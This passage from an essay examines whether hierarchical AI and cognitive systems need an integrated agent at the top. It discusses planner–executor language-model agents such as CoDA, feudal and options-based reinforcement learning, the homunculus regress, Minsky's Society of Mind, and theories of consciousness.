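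2. As the executor, it starts with an empty record that contains only this subtask. It searches, reads the documents and writes a short result.
3. The program discards the documents and returns the result to the planner, which writes another subtask or gives the final answer.

The planner and executor share all their weights (the network's numerical settings) but receive different inputs. The planner gets the question and a list of earlier subtasks and results, but never the documents. The executor gets the documents but not the original question.

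The separation is meant to keep the model's input short. Suppose a question takes four searches and each returns 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). An agent with a single record accumulates 16,000 tokens of documents. Language models tend to overlook information in the middle of an input that long. If CoDA's executor reduces each search to 100 tokens, the planner accumulates only 400, and the executor has one search's documents at a time.

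Both roles learn from the same reward. The program makes several attempts at each question and scores each attempt mainly by its final answer. It then calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If four attempts earn rewards of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.73, so the advantages are 1.73 for the first attempt and −0.58 for the others. The update makes everything the model wrote in both roles during the first attempt more likely. The executor therefore gets credit when the whole attempt succeeds, whereas a lower level in Dayan and Hinton's feudal system earns its reward for obeying even a bad command.

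CoDA answered an average of 40.7% of questions exactly right across seven collections, compared with 38.0% for AutoRefine, which keeps everything in one record. The gap was much larger on one collection that requires several searches per question, at 40.8% to 32.8%. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of documents per search from 3 to 30, AutoRefine's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 0.49 to 0.24, while CoDA's barely changed.

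### What happens without CoDA's planner

AutoRefine, which Liu and colleagues present as CoDA without its hierarchy, is a separate program from earlier work, so other differences between the two could have contributed to the gap. They came closer to testing the planner directly when they added the planner and executor to another program, Search-R1, and its average rose from 31.2% to 37.5%. Most of the improvement came on questions that need several searches. On one collection of simple questions, the score rose only from 42.1% to 44.1%.

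Other tests kept the two roles but changed the training. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Version of CoDA | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full version | 0.50 |
| No reward for useful summaries | 0.45 |
| Instructions only, no reinforcement learning | 0.42 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 0.19 |

In the last version, the planner often answered immediately, without using the executor. The hierarchy collapsed into one level, as it can in the option-critic. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding a reward for using the required format. The designers again had to build in a preference for keeping the levels separate.

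However, the low score of 0.19 may have more to do with missing documents than with the missing plan. When the model skipped the executor, it also skipped the searches, so it had to answer from memory. The score therefore doesn't show that the planner is indispensable.

It also isn't clear how much of CoDA's advantage comes from planning and how much from discarding text. A model with one record could summarise each document and then delete the original. Liu and colleagues argue that deleting text would confuse a model that had always trained with the full record. That is a good reason not to introduce deletion only at test time, but a single-role model could also train with it. If such a model matched CoDA on the questions that need several searches, most of the separate planner's apparent benefit would be explained by the removal of old text.

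### Was the top level dispensable, or is the whole network the agent?

These experiments support two readings. The top level may have been unnecessary, since a network without a manager could do the same work. Or the manager may have merged with the worker, so that the whole network is now the integrated agent.

SAW is the best evidence for the first reading. It does as well as HIQL or better on nearly every dataset, without a component that sets subgoals while the program runs. A defender of the manager can fairly reply that the subgoals still had to be judged. In SAW the value function does this during training, and in the coffee network the researchers did it when they wrote out the correct sequences. This makes judging subgoals useful, but it doesn't mean a separate agent has to do it, because SAW's value function only produces numbers that weight the examples and doesn't direct the flat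 policy towards any subgoal.

The coffee network gives some support to the second reading, because its 50 units combine information about the current step and the wider task. SAW's policy also uses the full state and the final goal together. Both networks count as integrated if the word only means that the relevant information is combined in one place.

However, sharing one network isn't enough for integration. CoDA has a single set of weights, but neither of its roles has both the question and the documents, which helps it handle long inputs better. Its top-level planner has less of the system's information than a single-record agent would. Conversely, HIQL has a separate manager and worker, but both learn from one value function.

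On the second reading, the claim is also no longer about layered goal-setting. A top level directs other components, and a network that chooses every action alone has none to direct. If that network still counts as the agent at the top, then so does any flat policy, including one that learns to cross a three-square grid. The claim would then be true of programs with or without layers. It would also conflict with Kenton and colleagues' definition, because SAW's policy doesn't change after training, even if the world changes.

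Doing well as one network also doesn't make a program irreducible. When Nachum and colleagues merged the separate networks of their programs into one, performance got worse. The result could be different for SAW. To test this, an engineer could train one flat policy for the eastern half of the giant maze and another for the western half, with a fixed rule that switches between them at the boundary. If the pair reached distant goals as often as the single policy, the single policy's integration would be convenient but not necessary. If the pair failed mainly on routes that cross the boundary several times, that would be some reason to think the policy needs to cover the whole maze.

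## Does a chain of goal-setters have to end in an agent?

Dayan and Hinton's maze program works with a constant at the top of its hierarchy, and other programs work with a random draw or an auction there. Someone who thinks goal-setting must end in an integrated agent can accept these results and still argue that they leave something out. The arguments for this view start from the chain of goals itself, conflicts between a system's parts, and the difficulty of open-ended tasks.

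### The regress argument

The argument from the chain of goals has three premises:

1. Something sets every subgoal in a layered system.
2. Only an agent can set a goal.
3. The chain of goal-setters can't be endless.

So an agent stands at the top of the chain.

The claim that only an agent can set a goal looks false for ordinary machines. A two-line heating schedule sets the thermostat's target, and a random draw sets the final goal at the start of each episode in Srivastava and Jerath's program. A defender can answer that the schedule and the draw only pass on a goal that somebody chose. If "set" means "choose for a reason", then probably only agents set goals. But the argument's other premise, that something in the system sets every goal, is then false, because nothing in the running program chose one corner of the maze over another for a reason. The argument works only if both premises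 are true under the same meaning of "set".

A reward function determines what a manager learns to aim for. If the robot had trained on a different reward function, it would have a different aim. But a reward function fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, because it has no policy to change when actions start to have different effects. If someone locked the parcel in a room that the robot can't enter, the function would keep returning 0.

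The training process is a more promising candidate for the defender. Kenton and colleagues count it as an agent because it would have produced a different manager if actions had had different effects. On their account, then, an agent of some kind shaped every goal that a learned manager sets. But Q-learning, for example, only applies one correction rule repeatedly. Its objective comes from the reward function, so it isn't at the top of the chain, and it stops when training stops, while a manager with frozen parameters continues to set goals. If "agent" is loose enough to cover a correction rule, the argument shows only that something like a correction rule shaped the hierarchy, which few people would dispute.

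A person chose the reward in all these programs, but that designer is outside the running system. If she leaves the company, the robot will still fetch parcels. If she stays and changes the reward every Monday, it is fair to count her as a component, and then the system does have an agent at the top. But that wouldn't show that every hierarchy needs such a person.

Tracing the goals back past the designer doesn't help much either. Her goals came partly from her employer and her upbringing, and partly from natural selection, which isn't an agent in any ordinary sense. In an interview with Tufts Now (2020), Dennett compares a termite castle, which millions of insects build without a leader, with the Sagrada Familia cathedral in Barcelona, where the architect Antoni Gaudí gave orders to subordinates who gave orders to theirs. The cathedral's chain of command ends in Gaudí, but his brain consists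 of neurons that are each more clueless than a termite, so Dennett thinks the brain is more like the termite colony than people expect.

The argument also shares a weakness with the first-cause argument. If something must set every goal, something must have set the top agent's goals. A defender could allow agents to have goals that nothing set, but then it is unclear why the chain can't stop at a reward function instead.

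A chain of goal-setters can lack a top without being endless if it forms a loop. Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes a program with two parts, See and Move. To find out whether one block hides another, See calls Move to push the front block aside. To do that safely, Move calls See to check whether anything is in the way of the arm. Each gives the other tasks, so neither is on top. Minsky adds that such a loop needs some memory, so that See can keep track of its first job while it does the second.

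### The homunculus regress

In psychology, a similar regress counts against having an agent at the top. Saying that an executive in the brain chooses a person's goals doesn't explain how the executive chooses them, and putting a second executive inside the first repeats the problem. Philosophers call this inner person a homunculus. Principia Cybernetica Web, a website on systems theory, compares the explanation to a cake recipe that lists cake as an ingredient. *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* makes the related criticism that such theories may explain what a person controls but not how. It describes how psychologists, under the slogan "Let a hundred idiots flourish!", came to divide the executive into simpler functions.

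In his 1978 book *Brainstorms*, Dennett answered the regress by allowing homunculi as long as each one consists of less clever ones. To design a program that understands English, an engineer might start with a part that remembers and a part that evaluates, then divide each into simpler parts. At the bottom are parts that only have to pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. Each step down requires less intelligence, so the regress ends after finitely many steps and is harmless. The comparison at the top of the options framework is already as simple as picking the larger number, although the value estimates it uses are not that simple.

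Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, keeps this strategy but regrets having described the parts as an orderly committee. A computer's components get electricity whatever they do, but Dennett now thinks that neurons have to compete for energy and raw materials, and that the ones that connect to others most effectively win. He calls them highly competent agents, though not conscious ones in any rich sense. If he is right, a brain has many agents at its lowest level, none of which has the aims of the whole person.

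In *Reductionism ad absurdum*, Nizami argues that Dennett does not get rid of the homunculus. In his view, neuroscientists stand in for an imagined being inside the brain that examines the neurons' signals and draws conclusions from them. The objection has some force against theories of how brain activity comes to mean anything, but much less against an account of goal-setting in a program, where an engineer can follow every number from a robot's camera to its wheels without finding a step where somebody has to interpret it.

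Minsky's book applies much the same strategy as Dennett's to a whole mind. It drew partly on a robot that he and Seymour Papert worked on at MIT in the 1960s, which stacked children's blocks using a mechanical hand and a television camera. The part called Builder only switches on three others. Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts another block on it, and End checks whether it is high enough. Add calls Find, Get and Put, which call simpler parts such as Move and Grasp. Builder seems from the outside to know how to make towers, but it contains only switches that turn each other on and off. Minsky's rule is to check at every step that no part is intelligent, and to replace any part that has a complicated job with a group of simpler ones.

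Builder is a good example of a top level that doesn't understand its task, but it follows fixed steps, doesn't plan ahead and can't deal with accidents. Minsky, Papert and their students spent several years developing the hundreds of small programs the robot needed.

### Learning control without a homunculus

A critic could say that the intelligence in Builder came from the people who wrote it. In *Banishing the Homunculus*, Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly (2006) try to avoid this problem with a brain model that learns its own control. It covers the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that psychologists often describe as an executive, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deeper inside.

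Their main example is a test in which a person sees digits and letters one at a time and presses one of two buttons after each. If the last digit was a 1, the right-hand button is correct for an X straight after an A. If it was a 2, the right-hand button is correct for a Y straight after a B. The left-hand button is correct for everything else. The person must remember the digit for a long time but an A or B only until the next item, much as a manager keeps one goal while the worker takes several steps.

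The model's prefrontal cortex has separate memory slots, and its basal ganglia open or close a gate to each one. A typical sequence goes like this:

1. A 1 appears. "Go" cells open the gate to one slot, which stores the 1.
2. A C appears. It is irrelevant, so the gates stay closed and the 1 remains in memory.
3. An A appears, and a different slot stores it.
4. An X appears. Together with the stored 1 and A, it triggers a press of the right-hand button.

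The hard part is knowing which gate to open and when. Hazy and colleagues point out that unless the designer builds in this knowledge or the model learns it, an intelligent homunculus would have to work the gates. Their model learns from a simulated version of dopamine, a chemical that brain cells release in response to rewards. A rise in dopamine strengthens the Go cells, and a fall strengthens "NoGo" cells, which keep the gates closed.

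The reward for storing the 1 comes only several items later, so the model learns which items lead to a reward if it stores them. The dopamine signal then comes as soon as such an item appears, early enough to strengthen the decision to store it. The model learned the whole task by trial and error.

Experiments with people support this account of dopamine's role in learning. Parkinson's disease lowers dopamine levels, and medication raises them. As the model predicted, patients on their medication learned more from good outcomes, while patients who had stopped taking it learned more from bad ones. But this doesn't rule out a further executive that the model leaves out.

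Hazy and colleagues also describe a larger version for many tasks. One of its inputs contains instructions for the current task, and another can directly specify whether to store, ignore or recall an item, so some of the control again comes from the experimenters. Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly (2007), in *Towards an executive without a homunculus*, extend the model to choosing which stored item should guide the next action.

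In this line of work, the higher levels are built much like the lower ones. In the textbook chapter *Executive Function*, O'Reilly, Munakata and colleagues suggest that the brain learns when to update its memory or begin a plan through mechanisms very similar to those for movement. In *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum of Habitual to Controlled Processing* (2020), O'Reilly, Nair and colleagues describe a later model with nested loops of similar decision circuits, where a habit can run only if an outer loop permits it. The outer loop seems to have this control because of its position, like the top policy in the options framework.

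Philosophers still disagree about whether such work solves the problem. *Searching for the Source of Executive Attention* (2009) argues that existing philosophical denials of the homunculus problem depend on switching between senses of the supposed error. But it also argues that the evidence doesn't place an executive director, the agent at the top, in the prefrontal cortex unless one makes dubious assumptions.

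### The coordination argument

The coordination argument is about what an arbiter has to know:

1. The parts of a system often have aims that conflict.
2. If nothing settles the conflicts, the system gets stuck or works against itself.
3. To settle them well, an arbiter needs all the information and aims involved.

So the system needs an arbiter that sees everything.

Several working systems have managers that get very little information. Dayan and Hinton's managers receive only a coarse location, and CoDA's planner never receives the documents its executor reads. However, the parts of these systems mostly have compatible jobs, so the systems are weak evidence about conflicts between parts.

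Suppose instead that the parcel robot has one part for deliveries and another for keeping the battery charged, and that both parts assign a value to each of three possible destinations.

| Destination | Value for delivery | Value for charging | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Main charger | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Spare charger near the parcel | 8 | 8 | 16 |

If each part reports only its highest-valued option, the arbiter has to choose between the parcel and the main charger, and the robot misses the best option, the spare charger. The arbiter can find it by adding the two parts' values for each option, provided both parts report all three values. It needs six numbers and no information about corridors, parcels or batteries.

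The values can be wrong in a way that no arbiter could detect from the numbers alone. Suppose there is no spare charger, the robot is one step from both the parcel and the main charger, and the episode ends when it reaches either. With a discount factor of 0.9, the delivery part's value for waiting one step is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which assumes the robot goes to the parcel next. The charging part's value for waiting is also 9, which assumes the robot goes to the charger next. The sum for waiting is 18 and the sum for moving either way is 10, so the robot waits. The sums are the same at every later step, so the robot never moves.

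The parts can avoid this if they estimate values from what the robot actually goes on to do. Waiting forever is worth 0 to both, so moving becomes the better choice. Each part then needs information about the robot's joint behaviour, but not about the other part's aims.

The argument is more convincing if one part's values depend on facts that only the other part has. For example, the value of charging now might depend on the weight of the next parcel, which is available only to the delivery part. The parts can exchange this fact, but if there are thousands of such dependencies, it may be simpler to put all the information in one place. How much information an arbiter needs therefore depends on how closely the parts' problems are connected.

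Minsky suggests that a mind can settle some conflicts without comparing the aims involved. In his example, a child's mind contains Builder and Wrecker, which knocks towers down, and the two conflict over whether a tower is high enough. The longer they conflict, the weaker their shared superior, Play-with-Blocks, becomes against rivals such as Play-with-Dolls. If the conflict continues, Play weakens in turn, and Eat or Sleep takes over. Minsky concludes that a mind may not need a topmost centre of control, and he accepts that some conflicts never end.

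This is a proposal rather than a finding, and the results may be poor. For instance, when Sleep takes control from Play, Wrecker is briefly unrestrained and the child may kick the tower over. A parent who could see the whole situation would probably have let the child add one more block first.

### A shared reward and a single body

A defender of the arbiter can reply that something else unifies these systems. In most of the hierarchies tested, a single reward ultimately supplies the aims of every level. Most of the robots also have only one body, so the parts must together produce one action at a time. Minsky himself lists having a single body among the reasons people think of themselves as one thing.

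Merker (2010), in *Nested ontology and causal options*, argues for integration from a similar starting point. A brain that guides a body has to select a target, an action and the most pressing need. Merker suggests that the brain would benefit from bringing these selections together at a high-level interface shortly before it decides on the next action, and that this may explain why consciousness exists. His argument gives some support to the idea that information must come together somewhere, but an interface where three processes affect each other is different from a fourth process that gives them orders.

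The reply is right about the limits of the experiments. Coordination was relatively easy because the designers had given the parts a common measure of success. Auctions between policies with separate objectives don't need a shared reward, but they still need a common scale for the bids, and the policies control a single body. But neither a reward nor a body is an agent, since a reward is only a number and a body doesn't choose goals. If the unity comes from the reward and the body, it doesn't require an arbiter that sees everything.

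### The scaling argument

The third argument accepts that simple managers work in the published experiments and denies that they would work elsewhere:

1. Simple top levels have succeeded only in small, fixed tasks.
2. In an open-ended task, nobody can list the useful subgoals in advance.
3. To invent good subgoals, a system needs general reasoning that draws on everything it knows.

So an open-ended system needs a general reasoner at the top.

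The evidence fits the claim about small tasks fairly well. A constant was enough for Dayan and Hinton because the top-level task was always to find the goal somewhere in the maze, even after they moved it. The rule based on two distances only had to guide one arm to one cube. *NetHack* and the harder Atari games are much richer, but each still has a fixed score. Minsky's theory has a similar limitation. *Selfless Minds*, a chapter on the version he developed with Papert, notes that each agent in that version works only on small-scale "toy" problems.

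Hazy and colleagues raise the same problem about their own field, saying that perhaps the greatest mystery is where the "smarts" to control the system come from. An adult can usually do a new laboratory task after brief instructions and a few practice trials, while a monkey needs months of training. Neural network models at the time needed about as much training as a monkey, or more.

They suggest that people solve new problems without a general reasoner, by combining basic operations, such as naming and comparing things, that they learned during a long childhood. In a related experiment, O'Reilly and others trained a model to name, match and compare the features of simple pictures. The model practised each task on only some of the pictures, for example 30%, and was then tested on pictures it had seen only in other tasks. Only the version with an intact prefrontal cortex and a working gate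 generalised to a significant degree. This is encouraging, but the tasks were closely related and the pictures varied only in features such as colour, shape and size, so the result is weak evidence that such a model would generalise in an open-ended world.

*An evolutionary computational theory of prefrontal executive function in decision-making* (Koechlin, 2014) gives the scaling argument more support. Koechlin's theory concerns when to try a new strategy and when to keep using a learned one, a problem whose exact solution is too hard to compute. He proposes that evolution added ways of handling this problem one at a time. Rodents can judge a strategy from its results, other primates can also judge it in advance, and humans can also consider alternatives that they aren't using. If he is right, more flexible behaviour did require more inference at the highest levels of control. But these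 additions are specific to one kind of decision, so they fall well short of a general reasoner.

Even if an open-ended system needs a general reasoner, the reasoner may not have to be at the top. An IT help desk might assign problems to an expert engineer in order of arrival. The queue then determines what she works on, and this requires no understanding of the problems. Someone who thinks the top level must be an agent could reply that the engineer is the real goal-setter because she works out all the subgoals. That seems fair, but it supports only the weaker claim that the system needs a capable agent somewhere. Planner–executor systems do put a language model at the top, but this shows only that the design is useful.

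To test the scaling argument more directly, researchers could train the same worker with two managers, a small network and a general reasoner, and increase the number of different tasks from 10 to 100 and then 1,000. Some tasks should be ones the designers hadn't anticipated, since otherwise a simple manager might succeed only because of what its designers knew.

Suppose that as the tasks become more varied, the small network succeeds in 80%, 78% and 76% of attempts, and the reasoner in 85%, 83% and 81%. The reasoner is better, but its lead stays at 5 percentage points, so there is no sign that simple managers break down in more varied tasks. If the small network's success rates were instead 80%, 55% and 20%, the scaling argument would look much stronger.

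The researchers should also try the general reasoner as the worker and the small network as its manager. If this did equally well, the system would need general reasoning, but not at the top. They could also put the reasoner at the top but give it only a short summary of the system's state. If performance didn't change, the top level would need to be clever but not integrated.

### From robots to minds and economies

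These programs may be poor models of a company, a market or the outsourced minds in Bostrom's scenario. Minsky warns against a close comparison between the small parts of a mind and the members of a human community, because the small parts have too little knowledge to negotiate or to adjust to each other's interference. People can do both, and they can also refuse orders, hide information or leave, whereas a worker network is trained on whatever reward its designers choose. Without an agent at the top, human groups might therefore coordinate better than these programs, or much worse.

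A market also has many owners and no common reward, whereas in the experiments researchers can replace the manager and check whether the average return falls. Suppose a trucking company and a warehouse share a depot. Under a manager, the trucking company earns 10 and the warehouse 2, while under a fixed rule each earns 5. Total earnings are higher under the manager (12 versus 10), but the lowest earnings are higher under the rule (5 versus 2). Whether the rule can replace the manager without loss of function depends on what the function is, and the two owners may disagree about that.

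People and societies also sometimes need to revise their goals. A person may have to decide, for example, that a lifelong ambition was a mistake. A simple rule could trigger a review every five years, but the review seems to require weighing the ambition against everything else the person cares about. This is probably the best argument for an integrated agent, but most of the experiments provide little evidence about it because their designers fixed the reward or chose in advance which goals could come up.

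Minsky offers a partial alternative. He thinks one function of the self is to stop people from changing too quickly, since anyone who could cancel every plan at will would never finish anything. He describes once keeping himself awake to work on a boring problem by imagining that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. The part of him that wanted to work couldn't switch off sleep directly, so it used anger instead. On this account, a person's aims stay fairly stable partly because no single part has direct control over the others.

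That is a better explanation of how goals last than of how people choose new ones. On final goals, Minsky observes that any answer to "what purpose does that serve?" invites the same question again. Societies stop this regress through consensus, taboo or institutions such as law and religion. If so, a person's highest goals may come from a long social process that no one directs, though someone still has to decide whether to accept them.

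### Why replacing a manager can't test for consciousness

Researchers can test whether a task requires a particular manager by replacing that manager and measuring the return. This doesn't show whether the system has experiences, because a conscious robot and an unconscious one could both deliver 94 parcels out of 100.

*The Contribution of Prefrontal Executive Processes to Creating a Sense of Self* discusses a proposal by Francis Crick and Christof Koch that people aren't directly aware of their own thinking and planning, only of the images and words that these processes produce. Crick and Koch call the hidden planner "the unconscious homunculus", partly as a joke. If they are right, the part of a human mind that most resembles a manager is unconscious, so finding a manager in a robot would not be good evidence that the robot is conscious.

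To judge whether a layered system is conscious, we need a theory of consciousness, and two of the best-known theories focus on different properties. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, the mind contains many specialised unconscious processes that compete for access to a workspace with limited capacity. Information that enters the workspace becomes available to all the other processes, and this wide availability makes it conscious.

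By this standard, FuN's manager is a poor candidate even though it is in charge, because it sends its goals to only one worker. An auction includes competition, but the winner acts without broadcasting to the other bidders. Director comes slightly closer, because its manager and worker both receive the same compressed state, but nothing has to compete for a place in that state. A workspace could be simple and needn't direct anything, since its main function is to make information available.

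Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, is about physical cause and effect. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much the present state of a whole system determines about its past and future, beyond what its parts determine separately. Φ is zero if signals pass only from input to output. Under the theory, a flat policy with no memory or feedback would not be conscious, however well it crossed a maze. A recurrent network like the one that makes coffee could have some consciousness if engineers built it as a physical circuit with real feedback.

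If the same network runs as a program on an ordinary computer, the theory applies to the computer's circuits, and its supporters argue that these have very little Φ whatever program they run. In global workspace theory, the program's organisation matters much more than the hardware.

The two theories could therefore disagree about a manager and several workers that exchange information through a shared workspace. Under global workspace theory, the system would be a candidate for consciousness on any hardware that could run it. Under integrated information theory, it would be a candidate only on suitable hardware, and the conscious part would be whichever group of components had the highest Φ. That group might include the manager or consist entirely of workers.
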